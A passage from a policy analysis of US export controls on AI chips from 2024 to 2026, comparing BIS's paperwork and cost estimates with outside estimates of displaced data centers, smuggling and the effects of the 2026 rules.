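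It is unclear whether GAO wrote such a report on the framework or what BIS told it about costs and benefits. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) is a legal decision on a different question. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether the May 2025 announcement about the framework was itself a rule that Congress should have received. GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet final, but that the blanket policy of not enforcing the framework was a rule under the Act. The Commerce Department had argued that this policy was not a final action either. In GAO's view, then, export control rules must be submitted to Congress even though section 1762 exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

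### Comparison with the reporting proposal

The two analyses followed much the same form, but BIS published more figures for the reporting proposal.

| | Reporting proposal | Diffusion framework |
|---|---|---|
| White House classification | Significant | Significant |
| Paperwork | 5,000 hours a year | 800 more submissions, with no total hours |
| Companies affected | Zero to 15 | No estimate |
| Information approvals cited | One umbrella approval | Four existing collections |
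| Small firms | Certified that the effect would be minor | No analysis required or prepared |
| Public comment | 30 days, before any final rule | 120 days, after the rule took effect |
| Written answers to comments | Required with a final rule | Not required |
| Dollar value of costs and benefits | None | None |

Even if the 800 submissions had taken 1,200 hours in total, that would have been less than a quarter of the 5,000 hours estimated for the reporting proposal. Part of the gap is reasonable, since BIS expected AI developers to answer open-ended questions about testing and security, while most license applications involve a standard form. But the reporting estimate covered at most 15 companies, and the framework applied to chip sellers and buyers in most of the world.

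The earlier estimate was also easier to challenge, since trade groups had been able to work out the hours per company and dispute them. They could not do this with the 800 submissions, which came without a count of companies or a breakdown by type of filing.

The framework's preamble contains more qualitative reasoning than the proposal's. BIS described how AI could help with medicine, education and climate research, and how stolen weights could help terrorists or hostile militaries. It exempted open models after concluding that the economic and social benefits of publishing their weights currently outweighed the risks. It exempted weaker closed models partly to limit the economic impact on their developers. These comparisons of costs and benefits shaped the rule, but BIS quantified neither side. It made no similar comparison for the country caps, beyond saying that the low-volume exception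 and data center approvals would let beneficial uses continue.

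## Outside estimates of the diffusion framework's costs and benefits

Between January and May 2025, companies, trade groups and researchers supplied some of the numbers that BIS had left out of the framework. Most were numbers of chips, gigawatts of data center capacity or smuggled servers, and few were dollar estimates of the effect on the country. The chip makers' trade group and Oracle predicted lost sales but did not estimate their size. The AI developer Anthropic, which backed the rule, did not estimate the dollar value of the security gain.

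### Objections from chip and cloud companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to rethink the framework. Much of its comment describes how the rule would create work or distort orders. It said companies would apply early, and for more chips than they needed, to secure part of a country's cap or keep rivals out. A chip sent to replace a failed one could count against the cap. The exception for chip manufacturing did not cover repair or refurbishment, so both would need licenses. The low-volume exception excluded sales through distributors, even though a manufacturer usually has to know the final buyer to supply the right data center equipment.

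Each of these problems would add license applications, which suggests that BIS's estimate of 800 more submissions was low. The association's members file many of the applications, but it did not address that estimate or offer its own.

Its only worked example is about double counting. A second BIS rule, published a day after the framework, presumed that most advanced wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, fell under the same controls. In the example, wafers with a combined 0.9 million TPP pass through several countries during production and count against each country's cap, so the recorded total is 2.7 million. However, shipments under the manufacturing exception did not count toward the caps, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The double counting would therefore have affected only shipments outside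 that exception.

Nvidia said the rule would do nothing for US security. A Forrester analyst interviewed for TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash* thought the rule was "guaranteed" to hurt chip companies financially, but did not say by how much.

Cloud companies objected more to the limits on where they could put their chips. Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive vice president, argued in *America Last* that the rule shrank the middle group of 143 capped countries to three and a half. That figure is the 25 percent of its computing power that an approved company could keep in the whole group, divided by the 7 percent allowed in any one country. But this is the smallest number of countries that would use up the allowance. A company with 1 percent of its computing power in each country could serve 25. The 7 percent limit mainly hurt companies that wanted one very large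 site abroad.

Glueck's argument about compliance costs is stronger. He wrote that no data center abroad met FedRAMP High, the security standard required for approval, because one of its requirements is a US location. He also argued that chips in a cloud company's own data center pose little smuggling risk, since the company knows where they are. Oracle did not estimate the cost of compliance.

### Estimates of displaced data centers

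The most detailed numbers came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centers. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated that AI chips would account for more than 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in the middle group by 2027. They did not treat all of this capacity as lost, because American cloud companies could take over some of the sites and other projects could move to the United States or partner countries. They also thought total chip shipments might not fall much. They found that Oracle's plans were well over the limits and that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia came close.

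*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used SemiAnalysis's data to identify winners and losers, and ranked Malaysia first among the losers. Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half designed for advanced AI chips. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts. India came second, with about 3 gigawatts planned. Australia, a partner country with about the same amount, stood to gain the most after the United States. Because both studies rely on the same data, they don't provide independent evidence of how much capacity was at stake.

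CSIS put the cost of a planned 3-gigawatt campus in India at $20 billion to $30 billion and a 4.75-gigawatt one in Brazil at more than $90 billion, or about $7 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, 5 gigawatts would cost roughly $33 billion to $95 billion. The rule might have affected that much spending, but its cost would be much smaller. If a company builds in Australia instead of Malaysia, it loses only what it gives up in price, speed and convenience. CSIS also identified a loss with no matching gain for anyone else, which occurs when a specialized data center stands empty while its owner waits for approval and makes loan payments.

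### The security gain that supporters expected

The outgoing administration defended the rule at a January 13 briefing covered by Export Compliance Daily. Officials said American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that a delay would let China stockpile chips, as Huawei had done before earlier controls. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States or close allies and stop it from moving offshore as chip and battery production had.

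A week later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Silent Saboteurs*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out four months earlier. That is a shorter lead than the officials estimated, although one pair of models is weak evidence about a whole industry.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) of RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, wrote that the United States could use its control of advanced chips as leverage over how AI spread. He also wrote that cloud companies from the partner group would be well placed to lead abroad.

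Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that since late 2021, Chinese developers had increased their training compute about threefold a year, compared with fivefold for American developers. It also cites a projection that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much for training. Both figures mainly concern controls on China that already existed. The framework would have added to those controls by making them harder to evade.

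Anthropic's evidence of smuggling is uneven. One of its cases involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million that reached China through a South Korean company. At $226 each, about 1 percent of the price of an H100, they cannot have been advanced AI chips. Another case, in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud, did involve servers with Nvidia chips. Anthropic also asked the government to lower the low-volume exception's yearly limit of 1,700 H100s, arguing that smugglers could exploit it. It estimated the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million.

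*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated two routes: shell companies that re-export small orders, and real cloud companies that buy many chips and pass some on. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

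A later report, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gave a higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. Adding up alleged diversions and adjusting for undetected cases gave about 530,000. Multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each handled, and adjusting for chips that bypassed them, gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but this only modestly supports either one, because the first depends on an assumed detection rate of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the second borrows heavily from CNAS's earlier model.

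Two alleged schemes account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In one, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that the Malaysian data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. If true, this weakens Glueck's argument that chips in a cloud company's data center are safe, at least for companies less established than Oracle.

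The framework might have made schemes this large harder. A buyer of that size in the middle group would have needed a license or data center approval, and approved companies had to report their inventories. Epoch AI's figure for the Supermicro case is 141,000 H100-equivalents. To move that many through the low-volume exception in one year, smugglers would have needed 83 buyers, each with a signed certificate. But sending the chips to China was already illegal, and people who break that law may also sign false certificates. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen described smugglers who prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

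The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave smuggling as a reason for the framework to cover the whole world. Smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States put controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, and Carnegie expected new controls on Southeast Asia to push it to India or Latin America.

### Funding, baselines and transfers

The main outside estimates differ in how they treat transfers and in what they compare the rule with. A transfer moves money from one company to another without making the country as a whole richer or poorer, so analysts normally report it separately from costs and benefits.

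| Source | Funding | What it compares the rule with | Treatment of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Chip companies | Exports without country caps | Counts US sales lost to foreign rivals as losses |
| Glueck | Oracle | US cloud companies free to expand in most countries | Counts business lost to Chinese suppliers as a loss |
| Patel and colleagues | SemiAnalysis, which sells subscriptions | Data center plans in January 2025 | Separates winners from losers |
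| CSIS | General funds, no direct sponsor | The same plans | Lists winning and losing countries without a net total |
| Goujon and colleagues | Rhodium Group, which has paying clients | No single baseline; tests the policy's assumptions | Describes which companies gain or lose |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | A weaker or delayed framework | Counts data centers built in America instead of abroad as a gain |
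| CNAS | Donors | No comparison; estimates smuggling under earlier rules | Does not arise |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit institute | No comparison; estimates smuggling under the rules in force | Does not arise |

The United States loses when a sale goes to Huawei, but a contract that moves from Oracle to Microsoft is mostly a transfer between American companies. Patel and colleagues thought the rule favored Microsoft, Google and Amazon so heavily that they called it regulatory capture. Yet Google and Microsoft were among its critics, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*, so they may have expected the compliance costs and limits to outweigh any advantage.

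Supporters of the framework had commercial interests too. Goujon and colleagues pointed out that developers of closed models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would benefit if controls held back challengers in China. Anthropic also needed chips, which it said were in short supply for American developers, and limits on foreign buyers could have left more for it.

### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips

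The Semiconductor Industry Association and Glueck expected that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. Glueck argued that a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

China had few AI chips to sell in 2025. CSIS reported that Huawei's 910B chip performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best. It also cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that China would produce 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of that year, while American companies would install 14.3 million chips, more powerful than Huawei's, in the United States alone. Goujon and colleagues found that Huawei was building data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, as the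 main bottleneck in Huawei's production in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

How fast Huawei could improve was less clear. Goujon and colleagues cited a Financial Times report that the share of usable chips from its AI production line had risen from 20 to 40 percent within a year. Two months later, Anthropic said the share for the 910B had stayed at 20 percent since 2020. If the higher figure is right, the same factory could produce twice as many working chips, which makes the critics' warning more plausible.

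Prices inside China are better evidence of what buyers wanted. CNAS and Epoch AI both describe a deal for 2,400 smuggled chips worth $120 million, or $50,000 each. CSIS's figures imply a normal price of about $25,000 for an H100. Chinese companies had the best access to Huawei's chips, and some still paid about double the normal price for American ones. Buyers in Brazil or Malaysia would probably have preferred American chips too, at least while those chips were better.

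The critics' longer-term argument is harder to test because BIS never enforced the caps, so no buyer had to choose between waiting for American chips and switching to Chinese ones. CSIS expected wealthy countries in the middle group to use up their allowances first and then invest in alternatives over several years. They might also build on open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which do not require Chinese chips. The Cato Institute considered the worldwide spread of American models valuable in itself because it gives developers usage data for research.

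### Whether the limits would have blocked many purchases

The White House said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were for no more than about 1,700 advanced chips and so needed no license. That could be true even if most chips went to larger buyers. If 99 buyers order 100 chips each and one orders 50,000, the license exception covers 99 percent of the orders but only 17 percent of the chips.

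The caps were generous in total. At about 50,000 H100s each, 143 countries could have received 7.1 million, roughly a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's figures. But the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, and demand was concentrated in a few places. Assuming a server with eight chips uses 10 kilowatts, half of Malaysia's planned 3.5 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million H100s, 28 times the country's cap.

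Approval could have closed much of this gap, because chips belonging to approved companies did not count toward the cap. The association warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's allowance, but this applies only to companies without approval. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cluster of about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, costing roughly $1 billion, would exhaust a country's cap. The number of purchases the caps blocked would therefore have depended on how quickly BIS approved companies, and there is no record of approval times under enforcement.

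Patel and colleagues found that the largest American cloud companies already kept well over the required half of their computing power in the United States and were safely above the 75 percent minimum for the United States and partner countries combined. The two minimums would therefore have cost the companies little at first. They would also have kept few data centers in the United States that would not have been built there anyway, which weakens Anthropic's argument that the rule would bring construction to the country. Anthropic countered that foreign subsidies and cheaper energy would otherwise draw data centers abroad over the next three to five years.

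Sales figures from 2025 and 2026 weaken the chip makers' case. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues, citing falling H100 prices, doubted that Western demand would make up for Nvidia's lost access to Chinese buyers. Demand then exceeded supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that by October 2025 Nvidia expected $500 billion in orders for its two newest chip generations over 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of those chips through 2027 and said the company would still fall short of demand.

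When another customer is waiting for every chip, a blocked sale costs Nvidia little, and most of the loss falls on the buyer who goes without. But these figures come from Nvidia and describe a market without the caps, during a shortage. The association was concerned that foreign customers would design their systems without American chips, and the cost of that might appear only once supply had caught up with demand.

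### Whether other governments would cooperate

The framework included only some US allies in its partner group. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that it left out more than twenty NATO members. The correct number is 19, including Poland and the Baltic states, which CSIS described as strong supporters of US security policy. European Union officials also criticized the rule, and Goujon and colleagues noted that it split the EU's single market.

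Goujon and colleagues doubted that the United States and its partners had enough goodwill to agree on common security standards. They pointed to Japan and the Netherlands, which had tightened export controls but still let their companies service chipmaking machines installed in China. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work. CSIS expected countries in the middle group to comply publicly while looking for ways to depend less on the United States.

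The CNAS (2025) comment to BIS endorsed the framework's aims but reported substantial concern among international partners about its complexity. It urged BIS to limit any revised rule to what the agency could enforce, and warned that even a short pause could lead to a surge in stockpiling and smuggling.

Supporters believed that access to chips would be enough to persuade governments to cooperate. Anthropic argued that as long as chips were scarce, countries with large AI ambitions could get them only by investing in American infrastructure and following the export rules. Some countries would also have been better off under the framework. CSIS noted that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a license for any advanced chip, could now buy small quantities without one.

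There is little evidence to settle this. Singapore, which was in the middle group, charged three people with fraud in the $390 million server case in early 2025, so at least one government in that group was willing to act against suspected diversion. Bringing those charges was a much smaller step than adopting American export controls, for which BIS offered to double a country's cap. The caps were not enforced, so governments had little reason to accept the offer.

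## Withdrawal in 2025 and the chip rules of 2026

President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting proposal before BIS made the proposal binding, and BIS dropped the diffusion framework two days before companies had to comply. In 2026, BIS published two more rules on AI chips. The January rule made it easier to sell some chips to China. The November rule repealed most of the framework, limited remote access to chips abroad, and required licenses for five more countries.

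### The end of the reporting proposal

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, just over four months after BIS published the proposal. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new AI policy. BIS never issued a final rule, so companies never filed the quarterly notices or spent the estimated 5,000 hours on reporting.

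The revocation ended the President's instruction to collect the information but did not change the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can amend. BIS still planned to use its survey power and sought to renew the umbrella approval in August 2025. It could therefore have sent AI developers another one-time survey that year, as it had in January 2024. But without a final rule, companies had no duty to report on fixed dates without being asked.

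### The decision not to enforce the framework

On May 13, 2025, BIS said it would rescind the framework, tell its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS did not estimate how many hours or dollars this would save. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS had not fully worked out the new regime. The government's agenda of planned rules later listed the rescission, but BIS took 18 months to publish the rescission itself.

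BIS handled another rule more formally that autumn. In September 2025, it issued a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It suspended that rule in November by publishing a final rule, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). A year later, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension and included the usual paragraphs on White House review and paperwork. BIS could have paused the framework the same way, although with two days left an announcement was quicker.

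Withdrawing the framework informally created uncertainty about an older license requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going to a data center elsewhere. The framework had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the framework, companies asked whether the requirement still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

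For more than a year, a company selling chips to a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia had reason to pay a lawyer to find out whether it needed a license. BIS did not estimate these legal costs, and a count of burden hours would not have included them.

The pause did not affect a companion rule from January 16, 2025, which set out when chip factories should presume that a customer's design was a controlled chip. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave chip designers until the end of the year to apply for the approved status that made them easier for factories to deal with under that rule.

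### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would deny licenses to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory.

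To get the easier review, an exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States
- making the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely
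- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before they leave the country

The exporter must also list remote users located or headquartered in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

BIS again put its economic analysis into five numbered paragraphs. It expected 100 more license applications a year, taking 28.3 hours in total. It also gave a standard time of 29.7 minutes per application, which produces a different answer:

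$$100 \times \frac{29.7}{60} = 49.5\ \text{hours}.$$

A total of 28.3 hours would mean 17 minutes per application. BIS did not explain the difference. At $400 an hour, the difference is worth about $8,500, which has no practical importance. But this multiplication is the only calculation in the analysis that a reader can check, and its figures are inconsistent.

The standard time also looks too short for these applications. The exporter must state how many units it has shipped in the United States, assemble data on supply, describe the buyer's security measures and arrange laboratory tests. BIS allowed for a "minimal increase" in burden from reporting the test results, but gave no figure for that increase or for the laboratories' fees.

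BIS wrote that it expected more applications because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. This supports the explanation that there were few applications under the 2022 chip rule because companies saw no point in applying. It also means that a rule can increase the official burden by making licenses easier to get. The analysis counts the 100 new applications as a cost but leaves out the sales they might lead to.

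Those sales could have been large enough to put the rule in the costliest class, for which the threshold was back to $100 million a year by January 2026. If an H200 sells for at least the normal price of an H100, about $25,000, exports of 4,000 chips a year would reach that threshold. BIS called the rule "significant" but did not say whether it belonged to the costliest class.

BIS could have based an estimate on its own cap, which limited sales to China to half of sales to American customers. If a manufacturer shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 100,000 to China, worth $2.5 billion at $25,000 each. Actual sales would depend on how many licenses BIS approved and whether Chinese buyers wanted the chips, but even a range would have been more useful than no estimate. An analyst would also have had to account for new US tariffs on chips defined by the same performance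 thresholds, counting the revenue as a transfer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) said the tariffs arrived alongside the rule.

BIS also did not estimate how much danger would remain under the easier policy or how much the sales would add to U.S. leadership in AI. It had spent three years restricting these exports because of their military uses, but in January 2026 it called the easier policy necessary for the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership." Both positions could be right if the conditions on supply and customer screening remove enough of the danger.

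BIS issued the rule as final, without proposing it first. It cited section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, as it had for the framework, and prepared no analysis of the effects on small firms. It also set no comment period, though it had asked for comments after issuing the chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2025.

### Executive Order 14192 and the national security exemption

Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on January 31, 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. An agency subject to the order therefore needs to estimate its rule's cost in dollars, even if that cost is too low to require a full regulatory impact analysis.

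This could have given BIS a reason to produce the estimate missing from its earlier chip rules. But section 5(a) of the order exempts national security rules, and BIS claimed that exemption for a chip rule in January 2026, writing that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". The exemption in Executive Order 12866 leaves out rules on exports of commercial goods, but section 5(a) does not, so the same chip rule can be significant under Executive Order 12866 and exempt from the newer order.

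BIS avoided Executive Order 14192 by a different route when it extended the suspension of its affiliates rule. It classified the action as not significant, which was enough to put it outside the order. Since major rules can also avoid the order on security grounds, the two routes cover a wide range of export rules.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since without it BIS would have to repeal ten rules before it could block a shipment to a weapons program. But BIS could have claimed the exemption and still published a cost estimate, which would have helped the White House judge whether the claimed national security benefit justified the cost.

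The official figures for the January 2026 rule are below, beside those for the two earlier rules.

| | Reporting proposal, September 2024 | Diffusion framework, January 2025 | China chip rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | Proposed | Interim final | Final |
| Class under Executive Order 12866 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Treatment under Executive Order 14192 | Predates the order | Predates the order | Exempt as national security |
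| New filings | No figure | 800 submissions | 100 applications a year |
| New burden hours a year | 5,000 | No total | 28.3 |
| Standard time per license application | Does not apply | 29.6 minutes | 29.7 minutes |
| Standard time per license exception filing | Does not apply | 1.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| Companies affected | Zero to 15 | No figure | No figure |
| Exemption from notice and comment | None | Section 1762 | Section 1762 |
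| Small firms | Certified that the effect would be minor | No analysis | No analysis |
| Public comment | 30 days, before any final rule | 120 days, after taking effect | No comment period |
| Dollar costs and benefits | None | None | None |

The two totals are not comparable because the 5,000 hours were for answering open-ended questions and the 28.3 hours are for filling in a standard form. At $400 an hour, a year of paperwork under the January rule would cost $11,320, less than half the price of one H100.

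BIS's estimate of the average time for a license exception filing changed the most, from 1.5 hours in the framework to 5 minutes a year later. If all 800 of the framework's submissions had fallen in that category, the new figure would have cut the total from 1,200 hours to 67 with no change in the rule. BIS may have found that most filings are short emails, which would fit the certificates that the framework required, but it did not explain the change in the January rule. These totals depend heavily on standard times that outsiders cannot check.

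### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its second rule of the year on November 15, 2026, and published it four days later. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration now uses for AI. The announcement contains no estimate of costs or paperwork.

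The main new control concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that the diffusion framework was also meant to limit such rentals, but BIS never enforced it.

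Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million TPP, or

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}.$$

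BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products, because it considered them less dangerous.

This limit is far below the thresholds in the earlier rules. The reporting proposal would have covered clusters of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, more than 130 times as many. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 operations that both earlier rules used as a threshold for models. But BIS also wanted to restrict running and adapting finished models, which takes far less computing power than training them. Setting the limit in TPP avoided the reporting proposal's ambiguity about precision.

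The low limit makes it hard to estimate how much the rule covers, and some of the rule's details widen its coverage. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count together if a network lets them work as a unit, and that the control also applies when an existing data center takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. BIS also suspended its usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American parts. A cloud company therefore has to know who its customers are, who owns them, and how much computing power they use across its sites. It would have to do most of this work even if it never applied for a license.

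Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. A burden estimate would naturally start with the number of these data centers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS did not quantify how much computing power China had obtained this way. The article cites an Institute for Progress estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 (range 680,000 to 1.46 million), rising to about 2.8 million a year later.

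A rough calculation from that estimate suggests that the paperwork would take little time under any of the following assumptions. If Chinese companies rented 1 million H100-equivalents in blocks just above the limit, there would be about 1,300 blocks. At one license application per block and 29.7 minutes per application, the paperwork would take about 650 hours. If the average block were 10,000 H100-equivalents, 100 applications would take about 50 hours. Recommender systems would lower both totals, and data centers that buy from several exporters would raise them.

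The computing power itself is worth far more. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Los Lunas site implies a cost of $33,000 per H100-equivalent, so data centers with a million H100-equivalents would cost $33 billion to build. Under the rule, owners could still rent to someone else, especially during a shortage, so they would lose only the difference between what Chinese customers pay and what the next customer offers. Chinese customers would lose more, but under the reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4, an analyst would report most of that loss separately.

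Section 1762 exempted BIS from taking comments before it issued the rule, but BIS invited them afterwards, until January 19, 2027. The case for urgency is mixed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Wiley's lawyers described it as "long-awaited", and chip buyers had known since May 2025 that BIS planned some replacement for the framework. Advance comments might have been especially useful on the linked data center rule, which Morrison Foerster singled out for comment.

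### Five countries and the American exclusion

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a small commentary site, objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. Outside researchers had described alleged diversion in Singapore and Malaysia, including the Megaspeed case. A break-even analysis would need the amount of smuggling that licenses could prevent in each country, which can't be derived from an overall claim of higher risk.

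Companies headquartered in the United States do not need these licenses if the exporter reports the shipments. According to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), the monthly reporting cycle began on December 1, 2026. If 20 exporters each filed one report a month, they would file 240 a year, more than twice the number of new applications BIS expected from the January rule.

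The exclusion spares American cloud companies most of the delay, but not their local competitors. Suppose a Brazilian cloud company and an American one each want 1,000 H100s for neighboring data centers in São Paulo. The Brazilian company's supplier has to apply for a license and may wait months for it, while the American company's supplier only has to file a report. Some of the business the Brazilian company loses will go to its American rival, so that part of the loss is a transfer. The time the chips spend waiting for approval is a loss whether or not the American company gains business.

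### What the repeal saved

BIS removed the framework's worldwide license requirement, its country caps, the license exceptions for partner countries and small orders, the system of approved data centers, and the control on closed model weights. The exception for chip manufacturing and the framework's reach over certain foreign-made chips survive, although Gayed describes the change as a repeal of the entire framework.

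How much companies saved depends on the baseline. For example, if a Malaysian company wanted 10,000 H100s, the framework required a license until November 18, 2026, and counted the chips toward Malaysia's cap of about 50,000, but BIS was not enforcing either requirement. From November 19, the company's supplier needed a license but no longer faced a cap. The November rule was therefore less burdensome than the written regulations, but it added a burden compared with what companies had been doing for 18 months.

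The second comparison fits Circular A-4 better, because BIS would presumably have kept ignoring the framework without the new rule. The wording of the November rule supports this choice, since BIS wrote that the framework had "never been enforced" and described the five-country requirement as an addition to current license requirements. By that comparison, repealing the caps and the worldwide license requirement saved companies almost no paperwork, and the new controls account for nearly all the change in cost.

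The formal repeal still had some value because, until November 2026, a later administration could have resumed enforcing the framework without writing a new rule. A company planning a data center for 2028 had to allow for that. Removing the possibility might have saved legal fees and made some projects easier to finance. Those savings would be much smaller than the cost of obeying the framework. An agency that counted the full cost of compliance as a saving in 2026 would overstate the effect of the repeal, because nobody was bearing that cost.

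### Reports from AI developers in 2026

Neither of the 2026 chip rules restored the reporting duty that BIS had proposed for AI developers. In January, BIS asked exporters about their chips, their buyers and the people who would use the chips remotely. In November, it asked exporters to report shipments to American companies abroad. Under either rule, a developer could train a model with 10^27 operations in the United States without reporting to BIS. The repeal of the control on model weights also ended the framework's own use of the 10^26 threshold. The 28.3 hours in the January rule therefore cannot be treated as an update of the 5,000-hour estimate.

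California's SB 53 places duties on developers of very large models, but the state did not have to estimate burden hours under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers only federal agencies.

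## Whether a cost-benefit analysis was possible

BIS put no dollar value on the costs or benefits of the reporting proposal, the diffusion framework or the January 2026 rule on chips for China. It may not have been able to, because the benefit of a security rule depends on what an adversary does next, and few people would trust an estimate of that. Yet the day after BIS published the framework, it published a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars with an estimated cost of at least $160 million a year. A day later, the Coast Guard published a cybersecurity rule with an estimated cost of $138.7 million a year.

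### The case against an analysis

A regulator of industrial safety can usually learn from past accidents. If a type of valve fails once in 10,000 years of use, the regulator can estimate how many failures a better valve would prevent. The effect of an export control is harder to estimate from past data because smugglers react to the rules. If a control blocks 100 shipments and smugglers send 80 of them through another country, it has stopped only 20, and the regulator could not have predicted that from last year's figures. China might also respond by spending more on its own chip industry, so a control could weaken that industry for three years but leave it stronger after ten.

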